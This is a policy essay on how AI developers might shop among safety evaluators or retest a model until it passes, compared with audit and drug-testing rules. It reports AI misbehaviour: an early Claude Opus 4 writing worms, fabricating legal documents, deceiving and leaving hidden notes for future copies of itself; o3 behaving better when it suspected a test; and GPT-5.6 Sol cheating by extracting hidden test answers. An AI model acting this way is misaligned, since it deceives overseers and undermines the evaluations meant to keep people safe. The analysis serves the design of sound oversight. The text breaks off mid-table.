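The EU's audit rules address the opposite danger, that a company and its auditor become too close. Under Regulation 537/2014, a listed company, bank or insurer can generally keep the same audit firm for at most ten years. A member state can allow up to 20 years if the company invites other firms to compete for the work, or 24 if at least two firms audit it jointly. The outgoing firm must then wait four years before auditing the company again.

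Because the change is scheduled, it does not suggest wrongdoing. The old firm must give the new one access to relevant information about the company and its most recent audit. It must also share the detailed reports it wrote for the company's audit committee in earlier years and any warnings it gave to regulators. The new firm is supposed to look at the accounts afresh and does not have to agree with its predecessor about an unresolved problem.

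But rotation can also make shopping easier. The company still chooses its next auditor, and nobody will wonder why it left the old one. This is somewhat limited because the audit committee must normally recommend at least two candidates and explain which it prefers. The company could still choose the candidate most likely to accept its accounting, and if it expected trouble later, it could do so before it had an adverse opinion to explain.

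A separate EU law, Directive 2006/43, allows companies to dismiss an auditor during its term only on proper grounds, and a disagreement over accounting treatment or audit procedures does not count. This is close to a bar on changing assessor after an adverse assessment. But the restriction ends with the auditor's term, which may last only a year, and the company can then decline to reappoint the auditor.

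Italy has the longest experience of auditor rotation in Europe. It introduced the requirement for listed companies in 1975, and for many years auditors served three-year terms, up to a maximum of nine years. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) measured what happened around each change. The outgoing firm charged about 7% more than usual in its final year, but there was no sign that it cut back on work. The incoming firm spent about 17% more hours than usual in its first year, while charging about 16% less. It later raised its fees above the normal level.

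Those figures imply that the new firm earned roughly 28% less per hour in its first year. Rotation removed one source of dependence on the client but may have created another, because the new firm had a reason to keep the client long enough to recover the loss. That could make it reluctant to upset the client early on.

The same study found that the quality of companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change of auditor than later in the auditor's tenure. New auditors may need time to understand a business. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) points to another explanation. It found that auditors insisted on more cautious accounting in their last three-year term, when being strict could no longer lose them reappointment, than in the first two.

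The two explanations suggest different reforms. Longer appointments and better handovers would help if new auditors mainly lack knowledge, but a single non-renewable fixed term would be better if they mainly fear losing the client. The timing of the improvement fits fear of losing the client better, because an auditor learning about a client should improve most in its early years, not in its final term. Italy later replaced the renewable terms with a single nine-year appointment.

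The evidence is mixed. *Audit firm rotation, audit fees and audit quality* (Corbella, Florio and colleagues, 2015) found that audit quality improved after a change of audit firm among Italian clients of smaller audit firms, but not among clients of the four largest. All these studies infer audit quality from companies' accounts, usually by looking for signs that managers have adjusted their earnings, but ordinary changes in a business can produce the same signs. The studies cannot directly measure whether an auditor missed something it should have caught.

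Forced rotation would probably have bigger drawbacks in AI than in accounting. Large companies can choose among several audit firms that apply the same accounting standards, whereas specialist AI evaluators are scarce. A new evaluator would have to learn the developer's internal systems and build tests for its models. If that took even one year, the developer might have replaced the model several times before the evaluator was fully effective. With a fixed term and no renewal, an evaluator would no longer fear losing its next contract, but it would still fear losing access to later models.

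## Submitting a changed model again

A developer can also get a new result from the same evaluator by resubmitting the model, either unchanged or in a new version. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives novices substantial help toward a biological weapon. The developer might ask for the same test again, hoping the first result was a fluke (retesting). It might work out why the model gave this help, remove the ability, and return with the new version (repair). Or it might keep adjusting the model until the score falls below the limit, without learning why the score was too high (tuning to the test).

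Developers should be encouraged to repair a model after an adverse assessment, since that is how the assessment makes the model safer. But whether they are repairing the model or only tuning it to pass the assessment, they train it on examples of the behaviour that worried the evaluator, then check whether the behaviour has gone. A developer that trains its model to refuse the evaluator's 50 questions about pathogens may sincerely believe it has repaired the model, even if the model still answers similar questions worded differently.

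### Repeating a test until it passes

Drug manufacturers face a simple version of the retesting problem. They must test each batch before selling it, and a failed batch is expensive. In *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), the FDA describes firms that repeated a test until a batch passed and then disregarded the failures, a practice it calls "testing into compliance".

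Under the FDA's guidance, which is not binding, a manufacturer should first look for a laboratory error. If an analyst spilled a solution or an instrument malfunctioned, a retest can replace the failing result, though the manufacturer must keep the original data and explain the error. If the laboratory finds no error, the manufacturer should investigate production and may retest the same sample, often with a second analyst. It should set the maximum number of retests in advance and not change that number in response to the results. If the results are still unsatisfactory after the maximum number of retests, it must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation.

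A passing retest does not cancel an unexplained failure. The manufacturer should report every result and consider them all before releasing the batch. But once it has rejected a batch, it may run as many tests as it likes to find the cause. A similar rule for AI would limit the tests that count toward a verdict but leave developers free to run diagnostic tests.

The individual results matter as well as the number of passes. In one of the FDA's examples, a batch must contain 90% to 110% of the labelled amount of a drug. The first test gives 89.5%, and seven retests all give about 99%. If a full investigation finds nothing wrong with production, the manufacturer might reasonably conclude that the first result was wrong. But if the first test gives 89% and two retests give 90% and 91%, the retests tend to confirm the problem, even though both pass and the average of all three results is within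 the limits.

A federal court in New Jersey considered similar questions in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* (1993). The government wanted an injunction against Barr, a drug manufacturer, partly because of how the company handled failing results. The government argued that one failing result should condemn a batch unless the company could show the result was invalid. Judge Wolin called this extreme, because a single bad result among a million tablets would be enough to condemn the batch.

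He also rejected Barr's procedure for inconclusive laboratory investigations. Barr had two more analysts retest the sample. If both retests passed and the average of all three results was within the limits, Barr released the batch. A batch with results of 89%, 91% and 91% would pass, although all three are close to the limit.

Wolin declined to set a number of retests, because the right number depends on the product's history and the type of test. But he held that a company's procedure must specify when testing ends. An FDA inspector had testified that five passes out of six would not be enough to overcome an unexplained failure, but seven out of eight might be.

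The court also allowed a manufacturer to remix a powder if tests showed it had been mixed unevenly. But a manufacturer that often had to do this probably had a faulty process, which cast doubt even on the batches that had passed. Likewise, if an AI developer's models repeatedly fail and need repair, its training process may be causing other problems that no evaluator has tested for.

A later consent order required Barr to report failing results to the FDA for two years after the agency approved its process for making a product, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. Barr could leave out a result only if it had clearly documented a laboratory error.

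AI evaluators sometimes have good reason to revise a result. METR corrected its GPT-5.4 estimate for flaws in the scoring, which is much like finding a laboratory error. Rerunning the test because the developer disliked the score would be closer to testing into compliance.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The formula for trying several evaluators also applies to repeated attempts with one. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of a false pass at each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one false pass in five attempts is

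1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

To keep the total near 10%, the evaluator could make the test stricter, so that each attempt has only a 2% chance of a false pass:

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%.

This is the Bonferroni correction, a standard method that divides the acceptable total chance of error by the number of attempts. The total chance can never exceed the sum of the chances for each attempt, so the method works even if the attempts are not independent. But the evaluator has to know the number of attempts in advance. Otherwise, it can halve the allowance each time, with 5% for the first attempt, 2.5% for the second, 1.25% for the third and so on. The total then stays below 10% however often the developer returns.

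A stricter test also fails more safe models. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution, and the original test wrongly passes 10% of unsafe models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. Tightening the test to pass only 2% of unsafe models would make it wrongly fail about 31% of safe models at each attempt. Most safe models would pass eventually, but their developers would lose time.

Another option is to require two passes after a failure. If the test is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, an unsafe model gets through 10.9% of the time, compared with 19% if one passing retest were enough. A safe model gets through 98.1% of the time, compared with 90% if retests were not allowed. On these assumptions, a failure followed by two passes is as strong evidence that a model is safe as a single pass at the first attempt.

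This resembles the Barr procedure that the court rejected. The arithmetic looks favourable only because it assumes that the test rarely passes an unsafe product. A product just outside the limit might pass half the time, and allowing two retests would raise its overall chance of passing to 62.5%. A fixed retesting rule therefore works worst in borderline cases, where developers are most likely to ask for a retest.

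Independence is also doubtful for AI models. If an evaluator's test lacks the question that would expose a danger, the test will miss that danger every time it is repeated. Retesting an unchanged model helps the developer only if the model's answers or the evaluator's judgments vary by chance. But a developer that changes the model between submissions learns from each failure. The fifth version may be much more likely to pass than the first, even if it is just as dangerous, so 41% could be an underestimate.

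### Choosing the best of many variants

Developers usually finish training with several candidate versions of a model. They can have all of them tested and publish only the best result. The strongest evidence of this practice in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies had tested many variants privately and could choose which scores to make public. Between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, they identified 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google. When they included the leaderboard for models that handle images, they counted 43 from Meta. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

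How much this helped is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and reported two different figures: a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants and a gain of about 100 points from testing 10. On the leaderboard's scale, a model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of comparisons, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%.

The gain depends on how much the variants' scores differ. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a 50-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. A 100-point gain from ten variants implies about 65. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, calls the variance in the simulation arbitrary. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

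Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap. Two copies of the same model would often differ by this much by chance. But this does not answer the concern about selection, because a developer that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from chance. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different release candidates, the scores were 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

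The operators' strongest argument is that choosing a better model is not cheating. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out their objections, distinguishes real differences among variants from luck in the votes. It argues that helping a developer find the better variant is useful, and that the effect of luck disappears as new users vote. LMArena also says that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any provider can submit variants, subject to capacity. Several researchers who criticised LMArena work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

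LMArena is probably right that luck accounts for only a small part of a well-tested model's score, but its defence relies on votes that keep arriving after release. A safety evaluator that tests a model for four days before launch gets no such evidence, so a lucky result can stand for as long as the model is on the market.

A real improvement on one test can also fail to carry over to others. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show that the training would improve the model's standing with human voters. It still illustrates how a developer can raise a score much more than it improves the model.

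Singh and colleagues recommend a public limit on how many private variants a provider can test at once, such as three, and permanent publication of every score. LMArena planned a milder change, under which it would mark a released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. For safety tests, publishing the number of candidates the developer submitted would at least let readers judge how much selection had taken place.

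### How test results leak into later versions

Scores can reveal information about a test's answers even if the developer never sees a question. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 100 sets of random answers. By chance, about half the sets will score above 50%. If the person takes the majority answer to each question from those sets, the combined answers will score about 57% on this test. With 1,000 sets, they would score about 71%. On new questions, the person would still score 50%, having learned nothing about the subject.

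No evaluator is likely to assess 1,000 versions of a frontier model, but developers often learn much more than a score from an assessment. The evaluator may describe the model's failures or provide examples of them to help the developer fix them. The developer can train on those examples, write similar ones, or keep the training changes that were followed by better results. All of these can be part of an honest repair, but they make the old test a less reliable guide to the new version.

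Evaluators cannot ask a model to build a real weapon, so they use simpler proxy tasks. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if a model that cannot do it also cannot do the dangerous task. A model that a developer has trained to fail or refuse the proxy task may still be able to do the dangerous one.

Models can also learn to recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed passages in which the model reasoned that it might be in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A later version could therefore do better on a retest because it recognises the test more reliably, without being any safer.

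### Keeping some questions secret

The simplest protection is to test each new version on questions that the developer has never received feedback on. An evaluator could divide its questions into two groups, discuss one openly with the developer, and use the other only for verdicts. The discussed questions still show whether the developer fixed the original fault, while the others show whether the fix works more widely. If a model improves greatly on the discussed questions but barely on the others, its developer has probably tuned it to the test.

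New questions are expensive, especially when specialists have to write them and check that they measure a dangerous ability. Statisticians and computer scientists have therefore looked for ways to reuse secret questions safely.

In 2015, Dwork and co-authors proposed the "reusable holdout" in the journal *Science*. A researcher develops a model on one set of data, while an algorithm holds a second set that the researcher can't see. When the researcher asks how the model performs, the algorithm compares the model's results on the two sets. If they are close, it returns only the result from the researcher's own set, which reveals almost nothing about the secret data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the secret result with random noise added. Each noisy result uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget runs out, the researcher needs new secret data.

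Dwork and co-authors tried this on data in which the correct answers were random, so no method could exceed 50% accuracy. A researcher who repeatedly used an ordinary secret set to choose variables appeared to reach about 63%. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

An AI evaluator could use a similar approach. The developer would report its own result on the shared questions, and the evaluator would tell it only whether the result held up on the secret ones. The developer would learn that a repair had failed to generalise without learning which secret questions the model got wrong.

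Also in 2015, Blum and Hardt developed the Ladder, a method for competitions that allow many submissions. The organiser reveals a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Random changes to an entry rarely raise the score by that much, so entrants learn little from them, and the potential error in the best score grows very slowly with the number of submissions. In a safety test, the evaluator would report progress only when a new version was clearly safer than the developer's best earlier one.

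Both methods withhold information, so a developer that learns only that its model is "still failing" may not know what to fix. The open group of questions would therefore still be necessary. Both methods work best with large sets of similar, automatically scored questions, and are much less suited to a small team of experts probing a model for a week. Neither shows whether the model recognises tests or whether the questions measure the right danger.

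### The early version of Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version and advised against deploying it publicly or internally. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reports that Apollo saw the model try to write self-propagating worms, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. According to Quartz, Apollo also found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied.

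Apollo did not think the early version was capable enough to cause a catastrophe in this way. It based its advice on how often the model schemed and deceived when deception would help it achieve a goal.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) included Apollo's advice and the company's reply. The LessWrong post *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes Anthropic as saying that the findings largely matched what its own staff had seen. Anthropic attributed the findings "largely but not entirely" to the early version's tendency to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model. Anthropic had not yet mitigated this tendency when Apollo ran the tests. It traced the tendency partly to a training dataset it had accidentally left out, and said that later training had largely corrected it.

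Apollo does not appear to have tested the final version before release, so readers had to rely mainly on Anthropic's own judgment that the fix had worked. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it a "strange choice" not to hire Apollo again for the final evaluations.

Anthropic did not engage in evaluator shopping here, since it did not use a pass from someone else to replace Apollo's advice. A rule against changing evaluators would have made no difference, but a requirement to return to the evaluator that made the adverse assessment would have.

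Anthropic had a reasonable case for going ahead. It had given Apollo an unfinished model, found the same problem itself, and identified a plausible cause. It also published Apollo's advice, which was bound to attract bad headlines. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had recently faced criticism for system cards that were late or missing. If the public punishes a company for disclosing an early failure, other companies may not give evaluators early versions, or may not publish the findings.

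But "not entirely" leaves part of the problem unexplained, and Apollo was well placed to check what remained. It could have rerun its original scenarios on the final version and added some that Anthropic had not seen. This might have taken a few days, though even that can matter close to a launch. If the repair had worked, Anthropic could have published much stronger evidence than its own assurance.

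### When a changed model counts as new

Any rule on resubmission has to specify how much a model must change before it counts as new. If every small update counts, a developer can escape an adverse assessment with a few hours of training. But a developer that has fixed a fault will be stuck with the old result if only a completely new model counts.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lets developers skip some requirements, including outside evaluation in some cases, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been shown to comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, such models are also exempt from the requirement to publish summaries.

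The criteria have three main parts. The developer must have no good reason to think that the model creates materially different routes to harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks for the risk in question, apart from a negligible margin of error. It must also have no known differences from the reference model in architecture, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* points out that a developer will usually have enough information for this comparison only if it built both models.

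These criteria determine whether a favourable assessment of one model can carry over to another. A version that failed cannot serve as the safe reference model, so a developer that repaired it would need to compare the repaired version with a different model that had passed, or put it through the full assessment.

Claude Opus 4 illustrates a weakness in the benchmark test. Suppose the final version had received a favourable assessment, and Anthropic had then accidentally left out the same dataset when training an update. The architecture would be the same and the benchmark scores might barely change, but the update could be much more likely to follow harmful instructions. Anthropic could not report a difference it did not know about. A comparison should therefore repeat any test that an earlier version failed, even if the developer believes it has fixed the problem for good.

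Small changes can also accumulate. If each of ten updates is one point more dangerous than the last, each increase may fall within the margin of error, but the tenth update is ten points more dangerous than the original. The developer should compare each update with the last version that received a full assessment, rather than with the version before it.

The amount of change that warrants a new assessment should be the same whether the previous result was favourable or adverse. A developer that would call an update too small to require a new assessment after a pass should not be able to call a similar update a new model after a failure. Otherwise, developers could keep good results and discard bad ones.

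Brundage and colleagues offer another way to define a material change. They want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. An evaluator might specify that a pass applies only while the model has no internet access and a particular filter remains in place. This would cover changes that can make a model considerably more capable without altering the model itself, such as new tools or a larger computing budget.

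An evaluator could write similar conditions into an adverse assessment. In the biological-weapons example, it might require the developer to explain what caused the failure, and require the changed model to pass both the original questions and a new set that the developer has never seen. Setting these conditions before the developer starts work would make it harder for either side to change the standard once the new results arrive. The evaluator would still have to judge whether the explanation was convincing, and a developer that disagreed would need a way to challenge that judgment.

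## One evaluator or several, and whether to bar a change

A developer that must stay with one evaluator is bound by that evaluator's mistakes. In the illustrative example, each evaluator wrongly refuses 10% of safe models, but three evaluators making independent mistakes would all refuse the same safe model only 0.1% of the time.

Compared with letting developers try up to three evaluators, barring a change of evaluator after an adverse assessment would prevent 34 false passes and cause 79 more false refusals. The bar therefore does more good than harm if a false pass is at least 2.3 times as bad as a false refusal. For a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, the ratio is surely much higher. But unrestricted choice is a weak baseline, and some other arrangements reduce both kinds of mistake.

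The main proposals for frontier AI would not bar developers from changing evaluators. Brundage and colleagues would use standard contract terms to prevent shopping. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and that developers could be assigned one at random. The closest existing rule covers voting machines in the United States, where a manufacturer needs an official's consent to change test laboratories.

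### Barring a change after an adverse assessment

One reason to bar developers from changing evaluators after a refusal is that a refused model is probably unsafe, and a second evaluator would give it another chance to pass. In the example, a fifth of all models are unsafe, compared with 69% of those that one evaluator refuses (180 of 260).

The other 31% are safe, and their developers have a real grievance. That is a good reason to let someone check the refusal, but not a reason to let the developer choose who does it.

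Supporters of a bar on changing evaluators can also argue that the evaluator that found a fault is the best judge of whether the developer has fixed it, as Apollo might have been for Claude Opus 4. But that evaluator may focus on the old fault and miss a new one, or be slow to admit that its first finding was wrong.

A third argument is that evaluators can be franker if the client cannot leave. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, offers no remedy for this pressure.

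A bar on changing evaluators would relieve only some of this pressure. If it covers only the refused model, the developer can still choose another evaluator for its next model, and access to that model is what the evaluator fears losing. If the bar also covers later models, an evaluator would keep the clients it refused but could lose those it passed, so one that charges fees or values access would gain by continuing to refuse.

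Developers would also adapt to a bar on changing evaluators. Suppose again that three evaluators pass 2%, 8% and 20% of unsafe models. A developer that may try all three gets an unsafe model through 27.9% of the time, whichever it tries first. Under a bar, its chance is 2%, 8% or 20%, depending on which evaluator it chooses. The bar lowers the total risk but gives developers a much stronger reason to avoid the strictest evaluator. It would work far better if someone other than the developer chose the first evaluator.

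Finally, an evaluator needs a cooperative developer. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the test software. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement. A developer that distrusts its evaluator but can't change it could slowly hand over only what the contract requires. A bar on changing evaluators would therefore need to include enforceable rights to access and time.

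### Barring a change after a favourable assessment

If developers are barred from changing evaluators only after a refusal, a developer can still leave its evaluator while its record is clean. Barring changes after a pass as well closes this gap, and no one has to decide whether a report that contains only scores is adverse.

This bar would also preserve what the evaluator has learned. METR had a starting point for GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI updated answers it had given for METR's earlier risk report. An evaluator that has seen several of a company's models knows where they tend to fail, and can notice when a new version is worse than the last. If the evaluator changes between versions, a difference in scores could come from the model or from the tests.

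A new evaluator may also have weaker rights. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters report, describes Anthropic's current terms. Evaluators that have worked with the company before control their conclusions and what they publish, but Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones, on the grounds that they need time to learn how its models operate. But a developer with such terms could keep its approval rights indefinitely by changing evaluators often.

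The main objection to barring a change of evaluator after a pass is that passes tend to come from lenient evaluators. If developers in the example chose at random among the evaluators that pass 2%, 8% and 20% of unsafe models, the most lenient would account for two-thirds of the unsafe models that passed. The bar would then keep the developers of those models with that evaluator for their next model. A bar after a refusal does not have this problem, because the three evaluators refuse unsafe models at fairly similar rates (98%, 92% and 80%).

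Barring a developer from changing evaluators after a pass could also prevent a useful second assessment. Retesting a model that has already passed gives the developer no extra chance of a pass. If each evaluator passes 10% of unsafe models, a new evaluator would catch 18 of the 20 unsafe models that the first one passed, though it would also refuse 72 of the 720 safe ones.

A narrower rule could avoid this objection by letting the developer add evaluators but not drop them. This would fit what some developers already plan. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic expects laboratories to work with several evaluators at once and that its agreement with Accenture is not exclusive. Under the narrower rule, Anthropic could add Accenture but could not replace METR with it. A lenient evaluator would also stay, but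 its reports would no longer be the only ones.

Even this rule needs exceptions. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Whether or not the critics are right, a competitor of Anthropic that shared their doubts would have a legitimate reason to want a different evaluator, and so would a developer whose evaluator was slow or careless. Someone other than the developer would have to judge whether the reason was genuine.

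The bar on changing evaluators could last for a fixed term. The developer could not dismiss its evaluator during the term, and the evaluator would have to leave when it ended. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes the second rule, with evaluators rotating after a set period so that they do not become dependent on one company. As with audit firms, rotation would lose some of the knowledge that the bar is meant to protect.

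### How an early error becomes entrenched

Both bars are riskier if evaluators tend to repeat their mistakes. An evaluator can set the wrong threshold, use the wrong scoring convention, fail to draw out what a model can do (weak elicitation), keep using an outdated method, or hesitate to reverse a view it has published.

#### Thresholds and scoring

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on one scoring decision. METR gives models software tasks and estimates their "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated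 with the same basic test software.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An evaluator can count a cheating attempt as a failure because the model has not done the task, or as a success because the model may have been able to do it and the ability to find hidden answers is itself worrying. Discarding the attempts avoids the choice, but it left METR without data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

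Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, a limit METR did not set. Under the standard method GPT-5.6 Sol would not have needed them, but under the other two it would. An evaluator that used the standard method for one model would have a good reason to use it for the next, so that the results could be compared. If the method was wrong, every later result would contain the same error, and the consistency would make the series look more reliable than it was.

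METR avoided this by publishing all three estimates and calling none of them robust. It still concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An evaluator whose contract required a single number would probably have reported 11.3 hours. A second evaluator using a different convention could have exposed the problem, but a strict bar on changing evaluators would rule out a second one.

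#### Weak elicitation

ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI reasoning, faced a dispute about elicitation in 2026. In its ARC-AGI-3 test, models play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. In July, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, in long games, cut off its record of earlier moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

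In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing memory. ARC Prize treats the first score as a comparison of models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the second as a measure of what a model can do with its developer's features. For a safety test, the higher score would usually matter more, because someone who wanted to misuse a model would use it with all its features.

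This episode supports the bar in one respect, because ARC Prize changed its practice without OpenAI switching evaluators. A public, specific complaint may have been enough. But OpenAI had a reason to complain, since it wanted a higher score. In a test for dangerous abilities, a low score favours the developer, which knows better than anyone which settings would raise it. If the evaluator's harness is too weak, the developer has no reason to complain and the evaluator may never find out. Another evaluator with a stronger harness is one of the few things likely to reveal the mistake, so barring a change of evaluator after a favourable assessment is most dangerous when the assessment measures capability.

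#### Reused methods and published views

Tests also become outdated. OpenAI points out that many early evaluations treated a model like a chatbot, asking it a question and judging the answer, whereas current models use tools and work through many steps. An evaluator still has reason to keep an old test, because it has already paid for the test and can compare new results with earlier ones. Brundage and colleagues warn that standard procedures should not "lock in immature practices", and the same warning applies to a rule that bars a developer from changing evaluators.

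A test can even become falsely reassuring. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat and conceal misbehaviour fairly openly, and was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such incidents. If future models showed far fewer of these faults, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator that only counted visible faults on an unchanged test would record the drop as an improvement.

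An evaluator that reverses a published pass has to admit that it reassured the public by mistake. METR's review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report suggests how evaluators could make this easier. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, explained how the two differed, and recommended that readers use the original.

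The review also judged the report's evidence separately from its conclusion. METR found that Anthropic's survey of its own staff was too small and too vague to support much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the report. But evidence that had emerged since the model's release led it to agree that the risk was very low. Readers can therefore see which evidence METR's agreement depends on.

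However, part of that later evidence came from METR's own evaluations, so any undetected error in them would carry over into the review. An evaluator that reviews a company repeatedly will often build on its earlier work, and only someone who starts from different evidence is likely to notice a mistake in that work.

### Appeals and second opinions

An appeal lets a developer challenge a refusal without choosing the next evaluator. The rule of two passes after a failure also works here, with two new evaluators instead of two retests. If every refused developer appeals and all mistakes are independent, the number of unsafe models that get through, out of 200, rises from 20 under a strict bar to about 22, while the number of safe models refused falls from 80 to 15.

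This result depends on requiring two passes, because if one pass were enough to overturn a refusal, the appeal would amount to evaluator shopping.

Existing proposals are less specific. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when the normal review process cannot settle a disagreement, the parties should use a structured procedure such as arbitration, without holding up the rest of the audit. An arbitrator could decide whether the evaluator followed the agreed method, but would need technical help to decide whether the model was dangerous.

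Anthropic wants developers to be able to challenge a government agency's penalties through expedited judicial review. In one version of its plan, the agency could act on an independent evaluation that finds a significant risk of catastrophe, but not on its own assessment of the risk. That would limit the agency's discretion but make the evaluator's judgement more important. A court could check whether the evaluator was qualified and had enough access, but might still leave a mistaken refusal in place if the evaluation was well conducted.

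Appeals are also one-sided, since no developer appeals against a pass. In the example, the 20 unsafe models that pass at the first attempt would go unchallenged. A regulator could order a second assessment of a random sample of passes, or staff and other evaluators could have the right to request one. Without something like this, an appeal system corrects only wrongful failures, which are less dangerous than wrongful passes.

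Developers could be allowed to hire another evaluator after a refusal, provided the two reports are published together. No one would then have to judge whether the change was justified, and readers who saw the refusal beside the pass could discount the pass. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, made the related suggestion to Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their work so that others can judge its quality.

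ARC Prize's two scores show the weakness of this approach. ARC Prize labelled both, but they were not always reported together. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the 7.8% came from the standard harness. TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. In its launch announcement, OpenAI cited the 99.9% as evidence that Astra had reached the top of the test's range.

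A developer could do the same with a second opinion on safety, quoting the pass in its announcement and leaving the refusal in an appendix. The contract could require any mention of one result to include the other. This would stop the developer from publicizing only the pass, though newspapers could still report the results selectively.

### Panels and shared errors

With a panel, several evaluators assess the same model from the start. If each independently makes a mistake 10% of the time and a model needs approval from a majority of three, an unsafe model passes when all three make a mistake (0.1% of the time) or exactly two do (3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%), for a total of 2.8%. By the same calculation, the panel wrongly refuses 2.8% of safe models. A panel therefore makes both kinds of mistake much rarer, which no rule about changing a single evaluator can do.

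A stricter panel could require all three evaluators to pass the model. Only 0.1% of unsafe models would then get through, but the panel would reject 27.1% of safe ones, because one evaluator's mistake would be enough to reject a safe model.

These figures assume that evaluators make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that half the time all three give one shared verdict, which is wrong 10% of the time, and otherwise they judge independently. A majority then makes each kind of mistake 6.4% of the time (half of 10% plus half of 2.8%). The table shows results for the 1,000 models in the example under both assumptions. The last column gives the number of assessments if mistakes are independent and evaluators work one at a time, stopping once the outcome is settled.

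| Rule | Unsafe models passed, independent errors | Safe models refused, independent errors | Unsafe models passed, shared half the time | Safe models refused, shared half the time | Assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
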